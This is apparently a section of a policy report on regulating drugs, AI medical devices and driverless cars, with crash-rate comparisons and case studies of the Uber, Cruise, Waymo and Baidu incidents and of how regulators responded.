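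Part of the increase may come from longer exposure. If the new drug holds back the cancer, patients keep taking it after the control group has stopped treatment, so they have more time to suffer a severe event. Consistent with this, the increase was clear for severe events from any cause (a ratio of 1.16), but smaller and not statistically significant for those that doctors attributed to the treatment (1.05). Serious adverse events, a separate category, also showed no significant increase. A reaction in the third year of treatment still harms the patient, though, and the label at approval could not have included how common such reactions were.

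Song and colleagues also had to leave out 230 trials because they had no published update. If companies mostly publish updates for successful drugs, which patients take longest, the average could overstate the increase for cancer drugs in general.

Of the 99 trials, 97 supported regular approvals. The FDA therefore underestimated relative toxicity even when it had randomised trials and used its regular process, so abolishing accelerated approval would not solve the problem. But the study can't show that accelerated approval is just as safe, because it excludes single-arm trials, which support most accelerated cancer approvals. Those trials have no control group, so relative toxicity can't be measured.

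European regulators are also approving new medicines with less safety data. Bouwman and colleagues found that the median number of people who took a new medicine before its approval was about 1,900 in 2011 and generally below 900 from 2017 onwards. Some of the fall reflects a shift towards medicines for rare diseases, which have few patients to study.

### Follow-up duties in China and the United States

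China also grants conditional approval to cancer drugs on the basis of single-arm trials, mostly since 2020. Du and colleagues compared 105 of these approvals with the 161 American ones. China had published review reports for only 69, so some of the figures below cover fewer approvals:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up duties that cover safety | 37 of 201 (18%) | 39 of 97 (40%) |
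| Approvals that specify what the confirmatory trial must measure | 119 of 161 (74%) | 2 of 69 (3%) |
| Approvals that require a randomised trial | 109 of 161 (68%) | 36 of 69 (52%) |
| Approvals that allow more than five years | 55 of 161 (34%) | 2 of 69 (3%) |
| Unconfirmed approvals past their deadline | 18 of 67 (27%) | 4 of 78 (5%) |
| Approvals withdrawn | 23 of 161 (14%) | 2 of 105 (2%) |

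China asks for safety evidence more often than the United States and sets shorter deadlines, but it gives companies much less detail on how to obtain that evidence. A company that can choose its own endpoint after approval may choose one that its drug is likely to meet. The American requirements are more precise, but a third of them have deadlines so long that a drug could be sold for more than five years before anyone knows whether it works.

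China's low numbers of overdue trials and withdrawals don't yet show that its system works better. Three-quarters of its approvals are still awaiting confirmation, and many of the deadlines have not arrived. China also approves drugs that have a longer record elsewhere. For the 38 approvals that both China and the United States granted, China's came three years later on average, partly because companies applied later and its reviews took 380 days, against 222 in the United States. Some companies apply in China only after trials abroad have confirmed a drug's benefit. Chinese regulators can therefore learn from American patients' experience, which makes their conditional approvals safer, but they could not do this if every country waited.

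### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA also regulates medical devices that use AI, such as software that helps radiologists read scans. Nearly all reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker doesn't have to test the device on patients first and, unlike a drug company granted accelerated approval, has no general duty to run a confirmatory trial later. A recent paper gives the result in its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

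*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 of these devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. Forty-three percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period.

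A trial before clearance might have caught problems that appear so soon. When the study ended, 108 of the recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

A newer study is less conclusive about validation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled by August 2024, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But much of that gap may come from other differences between the devices. For a typical device with no earlier safety reports, the study's estimated chance of recall within a year is 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around each figure is much larger than the difference between them.

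The strongest predictor of recall in Ren and colleagues' model was whether the product included hardware. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Standalone software may be safer, or its makers may fix faults through updates that never appear in the recall records. Lee and colleagues could not count such updates either. A low recall rate is therefore weak evidence that AI software rarely fails.

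Lee and colleagues suggest requiring tests on patients before clearance, or granting clearances that expire unless the maker produces confirmatory data. An expiry date would give makers a reason to finish their trials promptly, because they would lose sales if the clearance lapsed. Makena, by contrast, stayed on sale while its makers contested the FDA's decision. However, a small firm with a useful device might run out of money before finishing its study, so the regulator would need to be able to grant extensions case by case.

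## Did places that admitted driverless cars sooner have more crashes?

The United States has one regulator for medicines and devices, so researchers can only compare products that took different regulatory routes. Driverless cars allow a more direct test because one company often runs the same cars in several states with very different entry rules.

### How companies get in

California's permission process has the most steps, running from supervised testing under the DMV to paid rides under the CPUC, but simple permits can come quickly. In March 2017 Uber received a $150 testing permit less than two weeks after announcing that it would apply, according to Fortune (2017). For its latest expansion, Waymo asked the CPUC in January 2026 for permission to carry passengers in 12 more counties, and the commission agreed about seven months later, in August. R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway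 in California*, an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, calls that fairly rapid for the state. Until August, Waymo's cars in Sacramento had to have a human driver.

Arizona wanted to attract driverless car companies. Automotive Fleet reports that its governor, Doug Ducey, signed an order supporting tests in 2015. When Uber arrived the following year, the Associated Press could not tell which state rules, if any, applied to the company (*Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (2016)).

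Texas now lets companies certify for themselves that their cars drive without human help. Tesla won approval on that basis in May 2026, according to OECD's *Tesla Receives Approval to Deploy Fully Autonomous Robotaxis in Texas*. New York has withdrawn a proposal to admit driverless taxis.

Nevada chose a middle course in August 2026, when it approved three companies to carry paying passengers in the county around Las Vegas. Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) lists the conditions. The companies must show inspection documents and insurance before they start, report crashes, and get approval before changing where or how the cars operate. Their fleets are capped for their first 12 months at 5,000 cars for Tesla and 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari.

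Tesla's cap of 5,000 cars is too high to limit exposure much. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 250 million miles a year, almost as far as Waymo has driven in total without a human driver. Oddly, Waymo has the best-documented safety record but a cap one-fifth the size of Tesla's, although the companies may simply have asked for different numbers.

### Uber's move to Arizona

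In December 2016 Uber began running self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the cars did not meet California's definition of an autonomous vehicle because a person had to monitor them constantly. After a week the state's DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars but offered to speed up a permit application, according to KQED, a local broadcaster. Uber refused to apply and took its cars to Arizona. The governor there, Doug Ducey, said, "California may not want you, but we do," although California had not turned Uber down.

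Uber gave in the following March and received a permit covering two Volvos and 48 approved backup drivers (KQED's *Now, Was That So Hard?*). Later that month, one of its cars crashed in Arizona, and Uber paused its tests. It resumed them first in San Francisco, where it had only the two cars (Fortune's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Back on the Streets of San Francisco*, 2017). Its fleet in Tempe, Arizona, grew to about 40.

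On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the Tempe cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 350 feet away. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only soften a crash, and relied on the backup driver to take over.

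The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's safety culture. The company had no safety plan or dedicated safety manager, had reduced the crew from two people to one, and switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

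### Would a permit have prevented it?

The California permit that Uber had refused to apply for would probably not have exposed these faults. California granted it soon after Uber asked, for the same kind of car, and 62 developers held one by late 2019. The permit may have protected people mainly by covering few cars. With two cars instead of 40, Uber would have driven about a twentieth of the miles, if each car drove equally far, but each mile would have been just as dangerous.

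The NTSB recommended that Arizona adopt a more demanding permit. Each company would have to submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and experts would evaluate the plan before any testing. Reviewers could have found that nothing would stop Uber's car if the software failed while the driver was looking away. Uber could easily have fixed the problem with the changes it made after the crash, when it put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking available and installed cameras that raised an alert when a driver looked away.

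But a review on paper might have missed the distraction problem. Uber banned phone use and already had a camera facing the driver, which would have looked adequate in an application, but it rarely checked the recordings. Uber also removed the second crew member during the test programme, so a permit based on the original plan would have helped only if the company had to report such changes.

Crash reports might have given an earlier warning. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor rear-end collisions, but one car hit a bollard in a bicycle lane, and another time the backup driver had to take over to avoid a head-on crash. Since 2014, California had required a report of every test crash that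 caused any damage. Arizona's agencies told investigators they had collected no safety information from the companies, though it is uncertain whether officials would have acted on such reports.

NHTSA, the federal regulator, did not require emergency braking, so switching it off broke no federal standard. NHTSA invited companies to submit their own safety assessments, but only 16 had done so by the time the NTSB reported.

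### Waymo under strict and loose rules

Waymo operates under both California's rules and Arizona's, and it publishes its mileage. The IIHS study that found 68% fewer crashes than human drivers also gives results by city. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and left out freeways. The intervals for individual cities in this table are calculated from Waymo's crash counts:

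| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Difference for injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% (−83% to −66%) | −81% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% (−56% to −4%) | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% (−87% to −36%) | −77% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% (−74% to +314%) | No Waymo injury crashes |
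| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% (−75% to −60%) | −81% |

When only injury crashes are counted, Waymo's record compared with human drivers was almost the same in the three cities with enough data, although Waymo's figures are based on only 14 crashes. When less serious crashes are included, Waymo did much better in permissive Phoenix than in tightly regulated San Francisco, but much of that gap probably comes from how police record human crashes. In San Francisco, 53% of recorded human crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes in San Francisco are never recorded. Arizona also has a lower threshold for reporting damage, at $300 compared with $1,000 in California.

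The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), is by Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction in crash rates relative to human drivers was for collisions between vehicles at intersections. The study by Teoh and colleagues took its mileage from this paper, so the two are not fully independent, but IIHS classified the crashes and made the comparison with human drivers itself.

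Waymo has since extended its figures to June 2026. They cover crashes in which anyone was hurt, and adjust the human rate for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raise it to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The intervals are again calculated from the crash counts:

| City | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles (95% confidence interval) | Human drivers | Difference |
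|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 (0.42 to 0.74) | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 (0.50 to 0.87) | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 (0.66 to 1.12) | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 (0.26 to 0.93) | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 (0.33 to 1.67) | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's rate varies little between cities, while the human rate varies more than threefold. The percentages in the last column therefore depend mostly on how dangerous human driving is in each city, or on how Waymo estimated that danger.

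Whether Waymo did better under California's stricter rules depends on the measure. It had 0.76 injury crashes per million miles in its two Californian cities combined, compared with 0.56 in Phoenix and Austin combined. But it had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the Californian cities, and 75% fewer in the other two. The streets differ too much for either comparison to measure the effect of the rules, though neither suggests that Waymo drives less safely where permission is easier to get.

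Strict rules may still have made the cars safer. Waymo develops one driving system for all its cities, so any precaution it took to satisfy California probably protects people in Phoenix too. If every state had been as open as Arizona was in 2016, Waymo might have built a different system.

The injury figures also make driverless cars look somewhat safer than they are. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so there were fewer people who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* estimates that this explains about 42% of the gap in injuries per crash between automated and human driving. Empty cars can't explain the lower rate of crashes of all kinds.

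A company's first miles in a city may be less safe than its later ones, though the evidence is weak. Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was 2.44 per million miles in 2023, close to the human rate of 2.72, and fell to 1.41 the next year. In Austin, its rate also started at about the human rate. These early rates are based on six crashes in San Francisco and two in Austin, and Los Angeles did not show the same pattern.

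### Companies that don't publish their mileage

The evidence for other operators is much weaker. Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, operated in San Francisco under the same state agencies as Waymo. Teoh and colleagues counted 32 police-reportable crashes by its driverless cars there, probably almost all in 2023. With that many crashes, Cruise's cars would have had to drive about 13 million miles to match the crash rate of the city's human drivers. Waymo's cars drove about 2.5 million miles there in 2023. Cruise's cars therefore probably crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, and perhaps more often than human drivers, but nobody can be sure without Cruise's mileage.

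Tesla's record in Austin is even harder to judge. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in one month, Tesla's robotaxis hit a fixed object head-on, hit another in reverse, and collided with trees, poles, buses and trucks. That list doesn't include the miles driven, so we can't calculate a crash rate from it.

Tesla's crashes into fixed objects are still a reason to suspect that its system is weaker than Waymo's, though they don't show how much weaker, or whether Tesla is more dangerous than a human driver. Only nine of the 736 crashes in the IIHS sample, which covered all companies and included very minor crashes, were with fixed objects. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* also finds that single-vehicle crashes make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share. Hitting a pole or tree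 is therefore unusual for a driverless car, and it is difficult to blame on another driver.

### What the federal order leaves out

All these comparisons rely on reports filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order. The order covers crashes in which the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. IIHS describes it as the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

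The missing mileage is the most serious gap, but the crash reports are also difficult to use:

- Several companies may report one crash, and a company may file several updates. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
- Waymo records the driver of an empty front seat as "none", while Cruise recorded a remote operator. A researcher who selects only the "none" entries for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other.
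- Tow trucks are a poor guide to severity. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. Fleets tow cars that can't restart their software, even when the damage is slight.
- The companies write the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. A language model that read only the descriptions recognised this in seven.

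The order's 2025 revision should remove many trivial incidents from the data, but Teoh and colleagues also want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location, with driverless miles listed separately. Researchers could then calculate a crash rate for each company in each state, which they need to answer this section's question.

### Who goes where

Counting crashes by state would give conflicting evidence about Arizona's rules. The state had the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car, but it also has one of the largest and safest driverless services in the world, and its rules can't explain both. In Arizona, San Francisco and Austin, the available evidence suggests that safety differed more between two companies in the same place than it did for Waymo from place to place. That comparison is uneven because only Waymo has a known crash rate.

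The Uber case shows how this selection effect can arise. Uber went to Arizona to avoid California's rules. An open state will attract careful companies that want to move quickly, but also companies unwilling to meet other states' requirements. If the careful ones drive most of the miles, the state's average crash rate can be low even though its rules let in a dangerous operator.

Waymo's results therefore provide little evidence about the value of an entry rule. A permit is meant to keep out, or improve, companies that would otherwise do badly, and we can't measure that by studying a company that does well everywhere. We also can't assume that California's permits achieved this, since the state gave them to Cruise, and to Uber once it applied.

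A better test would compare companies just before and after a state changed its rules, or follow those that failed to get a permit. Texas's switch to self-certification may allow the first comparison, but only if Tesla and its rivals disclose how many miles their cars drive.

### What delay cost

Where driverless cars are safer than people, keeping them out has a cost:

injury crashes not avoided = miles not driven × (human rate − driverless rate)

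Suppose Waymo would have driven a million miles a month (an invented figure) in its 12 new California counties during the seven months the CPUC considered its request. If it had 1.63 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers there, as it does in Los Angeles, it would have avoided about 11 injury crashes over those seven million miles. With the average difference across all its cities, 3.1, the number is about 22. About one of these crashes would have caused a serious injury or a death.

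The delay could have led to far fewer extra crashes than this. If Waymo had a fixed number of cars, the ones it couldn't use in San Diego were probably carrying passengers and preventing crashes elsewhere. New trips that don't replace human driving also don't prevent any crashes. And Waymo did not know its exact crash rate in the new counties, so some of the delay may have allowed useful checks.

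Delay at the very start probably does less harm than it seems to. Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020 but drove only 74,000 driverless miles there that year. Even at Waymo's current level of safety, those miles would have avoided about a tenth of one injury crash. San Francisco followed two years later and caught up quickly. Waymo drove 13.5 million miles there in 2024, compared with about 7 million in Phoenix from 2021 to 2023. But the early miles in Phoenix may have helped Waymo grow so fast elsewhere. If so, a late start everywhere would have done more harm than a late start in one city.

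The effect of New York's decision on crashes is harder to estimate. Waymo's record comes from cities with little snow, and California's latest approval excludes widespread snow and ice. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. If a company's crash rate is unknown, we can't even tell whether waiting increases or reduces crashes, because its cars may crash more often than human drivers.

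The present pattern of delay therefore looks backwards. California took seven months to extend permission for the company with the strongest public evidence, while Texas and Nevada approved Tesla even though the public can't see how far its driverless cars have travelled. A state could reverse this by promising a quick decision to any company that publishes its mileage and crashes, and keeping other companies' fleets small until they do the same.

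## How quickly did regulators act on driverless-car hazards that appeared after launch?

A permit review can catch only the faults that somebody thinks to look for. Safety also depends on how quickly the other faults are corrected once they appear. Three cases have dates precise enough to measure that time. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway roadworks. Also in 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan in one evening.

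### Cruise and the missing manoeuvre

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand their driverless services in San Francisco. The city attorney's office asked the commission to reconsider because it had not first made the companies meet certain safety requirements. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over the pedestrian, detected a collision and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

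By 16 October, NHTSA had written that Cruise might not have exercised appropriate caution around pedestrians. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, and the CPUC then suspended its permit to carry passengers. KQED reported that the DMV found the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. According to the suspension order, Cruise "failed to disclose" that its car had tried to pull over after the impact, which may have injured the pedestrian further.

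Without the pullover manoeuvre, the crash looks like a human driver's fault, and the driverless car seems to have had no time to react. The manoeuvre revealed a software defect, so if the DMV's account is right, Cruise left out what a regulator most needed to know. The collision was extremely rare, as Cruise said, but a car that pulls over whenever it detects a collision could repeat the mistake whenever somebody is underneath it.

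The case shows how much a regulator depends on the company's description of a crash. California could reduce that dependence by requiring companies to hand over the car's full recording after any crash that injures someone. Officials could then review the recording and find the relevant parts themselves.

Companies sometimes disclose crashes promptly. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report five days later. Cruise's driverless taxis never returned to service, which may have encouraged such candour, but one example from a different company is weak evidence of that.

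### Waymo's first freeway recall

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* reports that the company started with selected customers and some trips, with wider access to come later. Waymo had already driven on freeways for years without public passengers.

Five months later, Waymo's cars began driving past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. One did so on 11 April and five on 19 April, according to the company's filing with the federal regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars learned of closures.

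On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and the company reported it to NHTSA on 12 June.

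Waymo acted about nine days after the first incursion but formally reported to NHTSA 62 days after the incursion. The federal crash-reporting order would not have produced an earlier report, because it covers only crashes and none of these cars hit anything. The order covers minor collisions but not near misses, which can be much better warnings.

The April repair also seems to have fixed mainly the version of the fault that Waymo had just seen. Better information about planned closures could help a car that misses a ramp sign, but it would help less with a car that detects a line of cones and still drives through it.

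### What a software recall checks

In a recall, the manufacturer tells NHTSA that its product has a safety defect, says how many units have it and describes a remedy. The owner of an ordinary car then has to take it to a dealer. Waymo owns all its cars and can send them new software, so this recall was unusually quick. The company began updating its 3,871 freeway-capable vehicles on 16 June and finished on 29 June.

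According to the amended filing that NHTSA received on 2 July, the new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had driven into roadworks. The filing includes no test results, such as how many closures the updated cars had passed or how often they had made mistakes.

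In its letter acknowledging Waymo's recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA did not ask for proof that the remedy works. The letter is dated 17 June, when the remedy was officially still under development. It requires copies of Waymo's notices about the recall, eight quarterly reports and three annual ones. In another Waymo recall, over flooded roads, NHTSA insisted on an amended report describing the final remedy, but a description does not prove that the remedy works.

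The federal process did not require anyone to approve Waymo's first fix. Waymo declared the defect, wrote the repair, installed it and decided when to return to freeways. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June. Public rides restarted in Phoenix on 29 July, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Gizmodo noted that Waymo told reporters it would drive throughout its service area, including places with construction.

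California had more power because its DMV can restrict a company's permit. The DMV later said that Waymo had taken corrective actions after the May incidents. But neither the DMV's statements nor the federal recall documents mention a test that the cars had to pass before carrying passengers again.

Waymo's recall over school buses had already shown the weakness of this approach. In November 2025, an NHTSA official asked Waymo about a letter from Austin's school district (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). In it, the district listed 19 occasions on which Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, and asked the company to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. When Waymo filed a recall in December, it reported that every affected car already had the new software (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

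The violations continued, and on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. NHTSA can question a fix, but it did so about a year after this one went in, and after more cars had passed school buses that had their red lights flashing.

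### The second halt

The freeway repair failed sooner. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 and moved onto the shoulder before police blocked it (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt in any of them.

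The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order came six days after the Burlingame incident and at most 41 days after the first of the new incursions. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the order became public only on 17 November.

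The order applied only in California. Waymo also offered freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), and it withdrew them voluntarily. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it did so days after the DMV's finding. The cars presumably had the same weakness in every state, so road crews in Arizona, Florida and Texas depended on Waymo's judgement.

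On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and its only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. Rivers reported on 30 November that there was still no final fix. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer directing traffic, but then something blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished the update for this second recall on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing the recall.

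Some of Waymo's expansion happened between the two freeway halts. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a wider service area and a new vehicle on 14 August, when the repair looked successful and public freeway rides had been back for 16 days.

The freeway ban seems reasonable even though none of the 11 incidents involved a collision, because a car travelling at speed among people on foot could easily kill several of them. Waymo has a very good crash record, but the IIHS comparison with human drivers left out freeways, so it is weak evidence about safety there. Passengers who lose a freeway ride may drive themselves instead, but the ban was narrow. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, so the DMV could act quickly without giving up most of the benefit. The Cruise suspension,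 by contrast, ended all of that company's driverless service in the state.

### What evidence should a restart require?

The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its corrective action works, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo's cars must detect and respond properly to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This is a better condition than anything in the recall process, because Waymo has to convince someone outside the company. But the DMV hasn't announced a pass mark, and setting one is harder than it might seem.

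The natural measure is incursions per closure encountered. Under the rule of three, if the cars pass 3,000 closures without an incursion, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. If the whole fleet passed 1,000 closures a night (an invented figure), a rate of one in 1,000 would mean about one incursion a night. To be confident of fewer than one a month, the DMV would need a rate below one in 30,000. Establishing that would take about 90,000 closures without an incursion, or 90 nights of driving by the full fleet.

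A small test fleet would need much longer. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). It could add simulated closures and staged ones on private roads, including awkward layouts that a car might not meet for months. But these tests would cover only layouts that somebody has thought of, which was the original problem.

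Even 90 nights without an incident might not have shown that the first repair was inadequate, because the earliest incursions listed in the November recall came at least 98 days after freeway driving resumed. Fewer cars were probably using freeways for much of that time, so the lack of incidents was weaker evidence than the length of the period suggests. Regulators should therefore ask how many closures the cars have passed, rather than rely on the number of weeks without an incident.

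### Baidu's fleet stops in Wuhan

Baidu's driverless taxi service, Apollo Go, has its largest fully driverless operation in Wuhan, covering about 3,000 square kilometres. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of its cars there stalled in the road. Police attributed this to a system failure and said the passengers had got out safely. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the stoppage to a fault in the company's cloud system.

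The second failure was in getting help to passengers. A support line that can handle one stranded car may not cope when a hundred passengers call at once. One passenger said that the emergency button repeatedly hung up on him, that it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service, and that the rescue staff were very slow to come. Another got an answer within seconds and opened the door and left, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

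Apollo Go confirmed the next day that it had stopped taking passengers anywhere in the city. By 29 April, as Gioino reported, China had also stopped issuing new robotaxi permits. A freeze of this kind limits how fast exposure grows, but cars that already have permits can carry on. (Whether a national freeze works better than a local one is a question about central authority.)

The freeze lasted about three months. By 23 July China was authorising robotaxis again, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company, then obtained a licence to test in Shenzhen. It is unclear what companies had to prove to get permits again.

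Apollo Go returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan at the start of August, avoiding the crowded centre. This looks like permission granted in stages, which is a sensible way to restart. In Caidian, one of the three districts, customers could order a car but waited a long time without getting one.

Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its investigation's findings, but in September FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed. Baidu's engineers and the officials may know that the fault is gone, but other cities and rival companies can't learn from the failure. In July, while the Wuhan service was still shut, Hong Kong, which has its own transport regulator, gave Baidu a permit for tests with nobody at the wheel (Global Times' *World’s first fully driverless road test in right-hand-drive, left-hand-traffic system*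 (2026)). That decision may have been reasonable, because the tests are confined to the airport island and Hong Kong had already tried out remote monitoring there.

### How long correction took

The table treats Waymo's spring and autumn incursions separately, because a repair came between them.

| Case | First sign | Regulator informed | Restriction | Scope | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 2 October 2023 | By 16 October, but incompletely, according to the DMV | 24 October, by the DMV (22 days) | All driverless cars in California | None |
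| Waymo, spring | 11 April 2026 | Formal recall report on 12 June | From about 20 April, and again on 19 May, by the company (about 9 days) | Freeways | Public rides from 29 July |
| Waymo, autumn | 1 October 2026 or later | By 11 November | 11 November, by the DMV (at most 41 days) | California freeways; the company later added other states | None by 30 November |
| Baidu | 31 March 2026 | Immediately, since the cars blocked roads | 1 April, by the company (1 day) | All Apollo Go cars in Wuhan | Partial, in early August |

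All of these restrictions came far sooner than a typical drug withdrawal, which happens years after the first report of harm. One reason is that the companies own the cars. The companies imposed the two quickest restrictions themselves. California's regulators took longer, though in the autumn the DMV acted only six days after the incident at Burlingame.

The visibility of each hazard probably also affected how quickly regulators acted. A hundred cars blocked the streets of Wuhan in plain view, and police officers witnessed the Interstate 280 incident, but in the Cruise case the company held the decisive evidence.

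But these figures measure how long it took to stop the cars, which can mislead, as the Waymo case shows. The company's first restriction came about nine days after the first incursion in Phoenix, and the California ban came seven months after that incursion. During those seven months, the cars spent long periods driving on freeways with a fault that Waymo believed it had fixed. If a restriction ends before the repair works, the public is exposed again, and *D* in the break-even rule should include that exposure.

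### Why testing and crash rates missed these hazards

In at least two of the three cases, the setting made a normally safe manoeuvre dangerous. Cruise's car pulled over after a collision while a person was under it. Waymo's cars put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of roadworks, where there were workers behind the cones. In Wuhan, a hundred cars stopped at the same moment. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily thought they had stopped as a deliberate precaution after a self-check found something wrong, though Baidu hasn't confirmed this. A test of whether a car pulls over or stops when it should would have passed all of these cars.

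Emergency scenes are especially hard to test for because people improvise. A police officer may wave a car through a red light and then disappear behind a truck. Roadworks are also hard to test for because they move every night. Waymo drove its cars on freeways for years before the public launch without discovering how they would fail around roadworks, so a slightly longer test would probably not have helped much.

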